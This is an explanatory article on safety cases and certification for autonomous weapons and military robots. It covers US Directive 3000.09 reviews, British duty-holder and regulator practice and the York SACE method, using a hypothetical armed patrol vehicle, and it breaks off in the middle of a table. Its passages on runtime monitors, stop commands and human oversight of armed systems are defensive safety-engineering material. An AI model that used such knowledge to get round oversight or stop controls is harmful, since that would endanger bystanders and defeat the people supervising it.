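# Safety cases for autonomous weapons and military robots, and why some systems fail certification

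## What a safety case is and what it means to certify a military system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators in many hazardous industries expect one before letting a plant or machine run, and the British armed forces have for years asked for one with the equipment they buy, from minor fittings to whole warships. A project team or its contractors write the case, and somebody else, such as a regulator or a senior officer, judges whether it is good enough to put the system into use.

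A safety case is harder to make for a military robot than for most machines. A vehicle that steers itself, or a weapon that finds its own targets, works without a person controlling it from moment to moment, so its safety case has to cover decisions that a trained driver or gunner would otherwise make.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its project teams, requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The second phrase is more important, because nobody can show that a system is safe for every use in every environment. For example, an engineer can try to show that a lorry is safe for a licensed driver to take ten tonnes along a surfaced road.

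Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a safety case into three parts. The claim states the property the writer wants to establish. The evidence is what people know about the system's design, construction and tests. The argument is the reasoning that must give grounds for thinking the evidence is enough to support the claim.

Older certification methods mostly left out the argument for why the evidence shows a system is safe. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airliners, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and developers can meet them all without explaining why those objectives make an aeroplane safe. Airliner software has a very good safety record, so the method plainly works there. But such guidelines are based on experience with earlier systems, and Rushby worries that they may miss the hazards of systems unlike their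 predecessors, a concern that applies to armed robots.

Suppose an office manager wants to put an electric kettle in the staff kitchen. A very small safety case could claim that the kettle is acceptably safe there for adults boiling water. The argument is that a kettle can hurt people by electric shock, by scalding or by catching fire when it boils dry, and that there are adequate controls for each hazard. For shock, the evidence is the manufacturer's certificate of conformity with the electrical standard and a recent inspection of the lead. For scalding, it is a locking lid and a deep worktop. For fire, it is a test in which an empty kettle of the same model switched itself off.

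Even this case has weak points. The test result counts only if the kettle in the kitchen matches the one tested. The list of dangers may be incomplete. And if the manager gives the kettle to a nursery, where toddlers pull on leads, the claim no longer holds, even though all the evidence is still true.

In *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, Inge, Gardner and Brooking propose a safety case for simple naval equipment that is not much longer than the kettle's. It consists of a template argument with references to the certificates, test results and manuals for each item. They warn that it is not enough to write that "documentation" controls a hazard. The writer has to name the document and check that it contains the relevant instructions. A case for a warship or an armed robot has the same three parts as the kettle's, but its main claim is broken down into layers of smaller ones.

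A safety case cannot prove that a system is safe. Engineers have limited time and money to examine the potentially endless circumstances a system might meet and ways it might fail. Rushby therefore treats the steps of the argument as inductive, meaning that the evidence can strongly support each step without making it certain.

Critics also object to how people write safety cases in practice. Inge and colleagues, two of whom work for the ministry's procurement organisation, describe documents that consultants add to a finished product, with little access to its designers or future users. Critics have also found confirmation bias, where the writers assume that the system is safe and collect evidence to support that. The existence of a safety case is therefore weak evidence of safety, and someone has to read it and look for flaws.

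### Hazards, operating domains and acceptable risk

A hypothetical armed ground robot, the patrol vehicle, will illustrate the other basic terms. It guards a fenced zone and may fire only on vehicles.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage. For the patrol vehicle, hazards include brakes that fade on a wet slope, a weapon that stays live while mechanics work on it, and a recognition program that labels a group of people as a truck. A hazard can exist for months without causing an accident, as when the brakes fade but nobody is standing at the bottom of the slope.

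The operating domain is the range of places, weather, traffic, targets and enemy action that the safety case covers. For the patrol vehicle, it might be the ground inside the fence, by day or night, in rain but not snow, with no civilian traffic. An edge condition is a situation at or beyond the limits of what the system was designed, trained or tested for, such as a blizzard, a lorry under camouflage netting, or a family that came through a hole in the fence.

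The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on military and intelligence uses of AI, uses similar definitions. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness extends to performance "outside intended operating conditions". There may be excellent evidence that a robot is reliable and almost none that it is robust. That gap is dangerous in war because an enemy who learns the limits of the robot's intended operating conditions has every reason to push it past them.

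The UK Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to show that every identified risk is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ALARP comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death underground, the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

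Suppose a £2,000 sensor would stop the patrol vehicle from reversing into mechanics, and without it the fleet would injure someone every few years. Leaving the sensor off would fail the test, whereas declining to spend £50 million to remove a remote chance of a bruised foot would pass. The test has no fixed threshold, so the writers have to set out which further precautions they considered and why they rejected them. The remaining risk must also be tolerable, because a risk can be as low as practicable and still be too high.

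### Degrees of autonomy

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States classifies weapons by the human role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. The Department of Defense defines the categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current debate. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

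A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may perform other functions on its own, such as tracking targets, timing the shot and steering to the target. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is close to this type. It is a loitering munition, a small drone that stays in the air until there is something to attack and then dives into it. In earlier versions, an operator did most of the flying, and the onboard guidance could pursue the selected target even if the radio link failed.

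An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets itself, but its operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in these terms, with an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice.

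A drone can change category when a unit changes its settings or orders. A safety case that relies on an operator approving every shot does not show that the drone is safe once the unit drops that step.

The boundary is also unclear for groups of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The patrol vehicle is a simpler case because "vehicles" is a general class of target. A robot that picks out vehicles and fires on its own is therefore an autonomous weapon system, and an operator-supervised one if a guard can halt it in time.

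The directive does not cover unarmed robots, though a driverless supply truck can still run somebody over and needs safety approval. The definitions may also change. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. In late September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated revision as a proposal under debate.

### How a weapon can be safe

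A weapon is meant to harm its target, so its safety case deals with the risk of harm to everyone and everything else. The Department of Defense describes weapon safety rules as a way to prevent occupational illness, unintended death or injury, and unintended damage to equipment, property or the environment. Even a hand grenade can have a good safety case, which would cover such matters as whether it can go off in its crate, or in the soldier's hand before the fuse has run.

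A person decides where to throw a grenade, so the grenade's safety case can leave the choice of target to training and orders. The safety case for an autonomous weapon cannot, because the weapon's software makes that choice. An autonomous patrol vehicle's gun behaves the same way whether it fires on an enemy truck, which is its job, or on an ambulance, which is the kind of harm the safety case should rule out. Only the recognition software distinguishes the two targets, so its accuracy is a safety matter as well as a military one.

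Firing on the ambulance would be an unintended engagement, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The US definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement can happen without a malfunction. The Department of Defense lists decoys, jamming, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations as causes of failure, along with coding errors and malfunctions.

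The department also accepts some risk. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging a target. A patrol vehicle that could not fire would never shoot an ambulance, but it would also be useless against a hostile truck at the fence, and the soldiers behind it might die. This makes weapons harder to make safe than factory robots, for which stopping is nearly always the safe action.

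### Safe, effective, lawful

A new weapon raises three separate questions that people often confuse: whether it is safe for those it is not aimed at, whether it works, and whether it is lawful. The answers can differ. A rifle that never fires is safe but does not work. An artillery shell may be accurate and lawful but liable to explode in storage. A laser weapon designed to blind soldiers permanently might work every time and never hurt its own crew, but a 1995 international protocol bans it.

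In the United States, different officials handle these questions. Lawyers conduct a law-of-war review, which the Pentagon has required since 1974. Wood and Hamilton explain that this review determines whether a weapon could be lawfully used. Testers establish what the weapon can do and where its limits are. Autonomous weapons may also need a senior-level review of whether they satisfy Directive 3000.09. Safety engineers follow their own standard.

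All this work draws on much the same evidence. If testers measure how often the patrol vehicle's software labels an ambulance as an enemy truck, the safety engineers need that figure, and so do the lawyers, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. But one approval cannot replace another. A lawyer might reasonably find that commanders could use the patrol vehicle lawfully in an empty desert, but that finding would not establish whether it is safe beside a village. Conversely, a commander who deliberately orders an attack on a hospital commits a crime, even though no unintended engagement occurs and the weapon may have worked exactly as its safety case described.

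### What certification means, and what failing it means

Certification covers any formal safety approval that a military system needs, such as a type certificate for an aircraft design, a release to service, or the agreement of a weapons safety board. Most systems need several. In Britain, the safety case supports submissions to many authorities inside the Ministry of Defence. Some issue certificates, while others regulate particular hazards. Approvals also come in stages. The ministry wants a safety case report before user trials, another before production, and another before the system enters service. The pre-trial report has to show that the trial's risks are under control. A robot that has passed that stage may still be restricted to the range.

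A system can fail certification in several ways, and outright refusal is the most obvious. In the US senior review, the instruction for a system that is not approved is "Do not develop or field the system."

Officials may instead restrict the system to conditions for which the evidence is good enough. Under the British guidance, which calls such limits caveats, the responsible official should consider how users will learn of them, who will enforce them, and whether they might create new hazards or interact badly. For example, the patrol vehicle might be allowed to operate only in daylight, and only while nobody is on foot inside the fence. Each limit is sensible alone, but together they send sentries into the zone at dusk, just as the robot is due to shut down. If it shuts down late, the sentries will be in front of an armed machine that is still running.

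The developers may instead have to redesign the system and resubmit it. This can be expensive for systems that depend on machine learning. Wood and Hamilton note that when a review uncovers a defect late, developers must rework every version already built on top of it. If the rework costs more than the system is worth, the buyer may cancel it, and the public record may then show a budget decision rather than a safety refusal.

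Finally, in cases of urgent military need, senior Pentagon officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The waiver covers only that review, so the directive's requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any such waiver.

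## Who must approve an autonomous military system

In the United States, engineers, safety boards and testers must approve a new autonomous weapon, and no single office certifies it. Some weapons also need the agreement of three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Britain relies more on a single safety case and on named officers who are responsible for it.

### Safety engineers, boards and testers

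The work starts with the programme office, the team that manages a system's development and purchase. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires this team to follow Military Standard 882E, a general method for finding hazards and scoring them by severity and likelihood. For the patrol vehicle, the team would change the design to remove the hazards it can, and add guards, warnings or procedures for the rest.

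Some risk always remains, and an official must formally accept it. A programme manager can accept minor risks, a more senior executive can accept serious ones, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept high ones. Representatives of the future users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

A manager whose programme is late and over budget may judge its hazards poorly, so the services also have independent reviewers. The Navy's reviewer is the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which it created after a 1967 fire aboard the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. A rocket had gone off by accident on the crowded flight deck, and 134 sailors died. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy's office for the safety of weapons and explosives, runs the board. Programme teams present their hazard analyses, test results and remaining risks to the board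 at several points before deployment, and a panel of software specialists examines the code that controls weapons.

The board is mainly concerned with whether a weapon can fire or explode when nobody wants it to. In an armed robot, the cause could be a faulty connector in the firing circuit or recognition software that sends a firing command for the wrong object. The board reports its findings to the officials who accept risk on a programme's behalf, but does not accept risk itself. An unresolved finding can delay a firing trial or a deployment.

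A system that flies also needs airworthiness approval. For Navy and Marine Corps aircraft, crewed or not, the Naval Air Systems Command issues a flight clearance, which sets limits on matters such as speed, altitude and loading. With no pilot aboard, the main risks are to people on the ground and in other aircraft, so a drone may get clearance to fly over an empty range but not over a town. The clearance covers only flying, so it does not show that a drone can tell a tank from a bus.

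Operational testing addresses that problem more directly. Developmental tests check a design against its specification, while in operational tests ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official independent of the programmes, approves the test plans for major programmes and any others under the office's oversight. The services arrange the tests for all other programmes.

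The directive's testing rules apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not the director oversees them. Testers must include realistic enemy countermeasures and look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when a system's parts work together. If the system contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. This testing takes staff and money, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

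### What the three senior officials verify

Ordinary weapons go through most of these steps too, but only autonomous weapons need the senior review, which happens twice. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior officer in the armed forces. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

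Formal development begins once there is a preliminary design. Fielding means putting a weapon, including a prototype, into operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so soldiers could fire a prototype patrol vehicle's weapon in an exercise without the second approval, but they would need that approval before taking the vehicle to war.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
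|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations have confirmed this for the system, its interface, the doctrine and the training |
| Limits of an engagement | The system finishes within the time and area that commanders intend, or else stops or seeks operator input | No separate item |
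| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences, including those from tampering and cyberattack | The protections are in place, and monitoring will pick up changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that fits the harm an unintended engagement could do | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
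| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the interface and switch functions on and off |
| AI ethics | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review deals with a design and plans, and the second mostly with results. The limits of an engagement and the risk to bystanders, two of the items closest to a safety case, are only on the first review's list. The second review still covers them indirectly, because the directive's general policy requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon keeps to its limits. But officials do not have to verify separately, before fielding, that the risk to bystanders is as low as the designers expected.

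The directive contains no numerical thresholds, though it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". If the patrol vehicle mistook one ambulance in 10,000 for an enemy truck, the three officials would have to decide for themselves whether that was good enough.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as loose, and the Arms Control Association notes that it has lacked a clear definition. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive's published text defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further operator action, and it sets out how to get them approved. That does not support a defence official's statement, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

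### Which weapons are exempt

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
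- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

The second group covers weapons like the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. A missile may be only seconds away when the radar detects it, leaving too little time for a sailor to approve each burst.

The patrol vehicle is harder to classify. If a guard supervises it and it protects a staffed base from trucks that rush the gate, it closely resembles the second group. But a truck usually has a driver, and the directive does not specify whether an occupied truck counts as materiel. If the robot guards an empty depot, or if nobody supervises it at night, the exemption no longer applies and the robot needs the full review.

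The service that wants a weapon is the first to judge whether the weapon is exempt. Acquisition rules should require the service to document that judgment before development and again before fielding, and it can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. The 2023 revision created the working group and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the process clearer without putting major new limits on autonomous weapons. Still, a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to interpret the exemptions broadly.

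Exempt weapons still need their other approvals, and officials are under pressure to grant them faster. In a November 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, many of which probably belong in the second group, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that these records go to a joint task force. Refusing a base its defences can get people killed, so it makes sense to record that risk. But an official who knows that every refusal will be recorded may approve a weapon too easily.

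### Changes and waivers

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. An existing non-autonomous weapon also needs both reviews if engineers make it autonomous, unless it belongs to an exempt group. Commanders in the field need the same approval to modify an exempt weapon, or to use it in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

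Moving the patrol vehicle from a desert base to a snowy one would probably count as a substantial difference, and adding people to its list of targets certainly would. It is less clear whether retraining its recognition software would count. A team that retrains the software every month may never make a single change large enough to trigger a review, yet after a year the vehicle may behave quite differently from the one the officials reviewed. The directive requires the service to test changes for damage to critical safety features, and to watch for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing, but those checks do not require the three officials to review the vehicle again.

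The Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 30 days after the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the senior review for an urgent need, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a copy of the provision in an online archive of AI laws. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex.

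Congress therefore learns of a waiver only after it is granted and cannot block it under this provision. A weapon could be in combat for four weeks before the notice arrives. The reporting duty also applies to any directive that replaces the current one, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renaming the policy. If a new policy dropped the senior review, however, there would be no waivers to report.

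### How many weapons have gone through the review

There seems to be no official public count of the weapons that the services have submitted for senior review, or that officials have approved or refused. When reporters asked about specific weapons in September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

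The 2025 authorisation act requires reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires those reports to cover legal reviews as well. The public, however, usually cannot tell whether a weapon passed the review, was exempt or had a waiver, or whether the review has ever stopped one.

### The overdue rewrite

All these rules may soon change. A White House memorandum, NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. That deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

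The memorandum gives conflicting clues about the new directive. It tells the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable here means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Officials might shorten the senior review because they see it as a barrier, or they might add to the evidence it requires. The memorandum also orders a review of the directive every year, whereas the Pentagon took more than a decade to replace the 2012 original.

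People who follow the policy disagree about how worrying this is. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared that the department would move too fast to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would like Congress to pass a law defining the human role in decisions about force. Others think the directive covers too little. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, even if the missile used in the strike is an ordinary one.

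The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 authorisation bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a Hudson Institute analyst who called this a "big change".

The Senate committee's version goes further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the existing senior review into law, so that a new directive alone could not abolish it. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

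The repository could be especially useful for safety cases, because near misses are often the best available evidence about rare accidents. The rule on intervention could be the hardest to meet, because no operator can stop a drone that searches for targets beyond radio range. The committee's summary requirements do not make clear how such a drone would comply.

It is uncertain how much of this will become law. Negotiators from the two chambers have agreed on a compromise bill, which The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) covered on 9 December. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels, an alternative testing pathway for some programmes and deputy directors for operational testing. None of the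 section headings in its research and testing title mentions the senior review, but negotiators may still have kept the Senate's rules, which could easily appear in another title.

### The British system

Britain has no close equivalent of the three-official review. Its main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence rulebook that covers all AI, from office software to weapons. It sets out five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Project teams must assess ethical risks as well as physical ones, and more senior people decide the most serious cases.

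Duty holders are responsible for physical safety. They are officers whom the ministry holds personally accountable for risks to life from the activities they command. Military aviation has three levels of duty holder. The delivery duty holder is often the commander of an air station, the operating duty holder is a more senior officer, and the senior duty holder is usually the head of the service. A duty holder who does not believe that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable must stop the activity or take the problem to the next level. Their personal accountability gives duty holders a strong reason to look for flaws in the safety case.

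Independent regulators check the work of project teams and duty holders. The Military Aviation Authority regulates aircraft. The ministry set it up in 2010 after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan with all 14 people aboard. Other regulators cover land vehicles, ships and explosives, so a British patrol vehicle would have to satisfy at least two of them.

The aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, set out its current position on AI in October 2025 in a notice titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (MAA/RN/2025/04). The notice treats AI in principle like any other way of building a system, so developers need enough evidence, of the right type, for the level of assurance required. Where AI replaces a human decision or older software, it may be enough to show that overall performance is at least as good as before,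 provided the old standard is still acceptable.

Engineers normally break a program's purpose down into detailed requirements and check each one, but the notice acknowledges that they cannot do this in the same way for AI software that learned from examples. The resulting risks are hard to quantify, and the notice tells developers to include that uncertainty in the safety case. It concludes that the regulator cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", meaning that the design of the whole aircraft has to limit the damage the AI can do. One way is to add a safety monitor, built with traditional methods, that keeps the aircraft's overall behaviour within bounds.

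For early projects, the regulator recommends training the software on large, high-quality datasets, then freezing it and using it only within a defined operating domain. It is much more wary of adaptive systems, which change their behaviour during use. Adaptive systems that perform safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. On smaller drones that do not go through full certification, such a system would probably leave a gap in the evidence, and developers might then need manual overrides, kill switches, "safety net" designs or limits on where the drone flies.

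Developers cannot close the gap with more testing either. The notice calls it "infeasible" to test an AI system's performance in all foreseeable operating conditions, and adds that testing cannot replace a sound development process. Developers should assume that the AI may behave anomalously and plan for it. They therefore cannot argue in a safety case that the software must be safe because it passed every test anyone thought of.

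The notice has a narrower scope than JSP 936, however. It covers AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. An armed drone could therefore satisfy the notice without evidence that its targeting software can recognise an ambulance.

### Scoring hazards or making an argument

Suppose an American team and a British team want approval for the same armed drone, whose navigation and recognition software learned from examples. The American team scores each hazard, and the scores largely determine which analyses and tests the software needs. Reviewers can then check whether the team completed them. The British team may run many of the same tests, and its regulator recognises technical standards such as DO-178C, but the team must also explain why the results are sufficient for this drone in this operating domain and why reducing the risk further would not be reasonable.

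The American method is easier to enforce because a government can put a list of tasks in a contract, and anyone can see if a test is missing. It works well when engineers know from experience which tasks matter, as they do for fuzes and firing circuits. They have much less experience with learned recognition software, so a team could complete every task on the list and still miss a fatal hazard. Rushby worries about this in standards that leave out the reasoning behind them.

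The British method works better when there is no proven list. If a developer cannot show compliance because suitable AI standards do not exist, the Military Aviation Authority still expects an argument from basic safety principles, supported by evidence from trials, testing and analysis. The developer must also keep looking for counter-evidence once the system is in use. The method's weakness is that it depends heavily on the official who reads the argument. A busy official who knows little about machine learning can miss the flaws in a confident, well-organised argument, and a gap in the reasoning is harder to spot than a missing test report.

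The difference is partly paperwork. Several items in the American senior review are claims that a safety case would make, such as that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. The three officials cannot verify that claim without some argument connecting the test results to battlefield conditions. An American programme could submit this argument as a written safety case with its request, but the directive does not require it to.

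## How the safety argument is built, claim by claim

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages that a team can follow to argue that an autonomous machine is safe. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. The authors work at the University of York, and most of their examples are civil, such as delivery robots, driverless cars and insulin pumps.

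The patrol vehicle shows how the method works for a weapon. Suppose a guard in the base's control room arms the vehicle's gun by radio and can order the vehicle to stop. Between those commands, the vehicle acts on its own, driving, watching the zone and deciding whether to fire.

SACE starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. It splits this into one claim about operation inside the operating domain and another about what happens if the system ends up outside it. A human driver who meets unexpected snow can slow down or turn back, but an autonomous vehicle will do so only if its designers planned for it.

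### Stating the operating domain

The team begins by describing what the vehicle does by itself, where it does it, and what it will meet there. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose operating domain includes "walls". Some laser sensors cannot detect a glass wall, so the description has to include what the walls are made of. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for adults and children.

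The category "vehicles" is much too coarse for the patrol vehicle. The base's own trucks, ambulances, fuel deliveries and a farmer's stray tractor all need separate entries. So do things that have nothing to do with guarding the zone, such as dogs, mechanics and sentries taking a short cut. But each added detail multiplies the number of combinations to analyze. Ten kinds of vehicle, six kinds of weather, four levels of light and five distances make 1,200.

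The evidence for this stage is a validation report. People who know the base review the description, perhaps using simulations to picture each situation, and the team compares it with records from similar machines in the field. Nobody can list every situation that might arise in an open place such as a city street. A fence greatly strengthens the argument because it keeps out most of what the machine might otherwise encounter, though an enemy may be devising situations that the team has not thought of.

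### Finding the hazardous scenarios

Next, the team breaks each operating scenario into steps and marks the points where the vehicle makes a decision. For each decision, the team combines what is really there, what the software registers and what the vehicle could do. Part of the analysis might look like this for an armed patrol vehicle watching the gate:

| What is at the gate | What the software registers | Decision | Outcome |
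|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Enemy truck | Fire | Unintended engagement |
| Ambulance | Ambulance | Fire | Unintended engagement, through a fault in the decision logic |
| Ambulance | Ambulance | Hold fire | Safe |
| Enemy truck with a sentry behind it | Enemy truck only | Fire | The burst may kill the sentry |
| Enemy truck | Ambulance | Hold fire | No unintended engagement, but the truck gets through to the soldiers |
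| Nothing | Enemy truck | Fire | Rounds may land outside the fence |

SACE defines a hazardous scenario by the situation and the decision, regardless of what the software detected. Shooting an ambulance is therefore one hazardous scenario, whether the cause is poor recognition or a fault in the decision logic. This stops the team from assuming that better recognition would solve the whole problem.

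The same analysis of other decisions identifies three more hazards: the vehicle could fire when nobody has armed it, leave the zone, or carry on after the guard has told it to stop. An independent expert then checks the list, because the argument covers only the hazards on it.

### From a safe operating concept to requirements

The safe operating concept specifies how the whole system must behave to keep the risk from these scenarios low enough. It must include a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE takes as given, although people may not agree on one. When the UK Law Commission asked the public how safe a driverless car should be, it offered three standards, including "safer than the average human driver", and none won a majority. The obvious comparison for the patrol vehicle is a human sentry, but sentries sometimes shoot the wrong people too, and somebody would have to decide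 how much better the machine must be.

SACE also leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance. In 2025 Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York published a broader framework, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It covers safety alongside ethical issues such as privacy and equity.

The patrol vehicle's safe operating concept might contain these requirements:

- The patrol vehicle shall fire only on a vehicle that is inside the zone and hostile.
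- While the weapon is disarmed, the patrol vehicle shall not fire.
- The patrol vehicle shall not leave the zone, or fire in a direction that could carry rounds beyond it.
- When the guard sends a stop command, the patrol vehicle shall halt and disarm within two seconds.

All four describe behaviour that an observer could check from outside. The concept can also set tighter limits that apply when something breaks. For example, if the thermal camera fails at night, the vehicle might keep patrolling with its weapon disarmed.

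The team then turns each requirement into requirements for the parts. The two seconds allowed for stopping might become 0.3 seconds for the radio, 0.2 for the computer and 1.5 for the brakes. The team also has to show that the brakes can stop the vehicle in 1.5 seconds on the steepest, wettest slope in the zone.

"Hostile" is much harder to pass down. Developers of recognition software work with labelled pictures, so their version of the requirement may be a maximum error rate on a set of them. Software could meet that limit and still cause the weapon to shoot the base's only ambulance if it is an unusual type. Hawkins and colleagues call such mismatches "semantic gaps" and want a written justification that each lower requirement keeps the intent of the one above. They leave the evidence for learned components, meaning software trained on data, to a separate York guide called AMLAS.

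### Design, failures and life outside the domain

The team must also justify its main design decisions. Backup parts are useful only if they fail in different ways. Low sun that dazzles one camera will dazzle an identical camera beside it, so a camera and a radar make a better pair. The design may also need a runtime monitor, a simpler, separately checked device that overrides the main system before it crosses a limit.

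A design that meets every requirement may still do something dangerous. Engineers look for such failures by applying a list of prompt words to each part, a technique called HAZOP. For recognition software, "more" could mean reporting two trucks when there is one, and "other than" could mean reporting the wrong kind of object. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible", for output that is wrong but looks right. This prompt is important for the patrol vehicle because a guard watching a screen is unlikely to question a neat box labelled "truck" around an ambulance.

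The team has to show that the vehicle can detect when it is leaving the domain, make the change safely, and then do whatever carries the least risk. The boundary can be hard to detect. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is cleared for rain but not snow, working in rain that slowly turns to sleet and then to snow. Designers can add a margin, such as by setting a limit of 12 km/h for a drone that is allowed to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h. They also have to prevent a machine near its limit from switching rapidly between modes.

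For most robots, the least risky action is to stop or go back. A patrol vehicle that stops in a snowstorm with its weapon disarmed will not shoot anybody, but it leaves a gap in the base's defences, and an enemy could steal its gun.

The last stage is verification, which supplies evidence that the system meets its requirements. Testing can use the real machine but covers only a sample of situations. A mathematical proof covers every situation in a model, but the model may differ from the machine. The logic that keeps a disarmed gun from firing may be simple enough to prove correct, but the team will have to rely mostly on testing and simulation to verify how the system chooses targets.

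### The patrol vehicle's argument in full

The top claim is that the patrol vehicle is acceptably safe to guard the fenced zone at one named base, by day and night, in rain but not snow, with no civilian traffic. It rests on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
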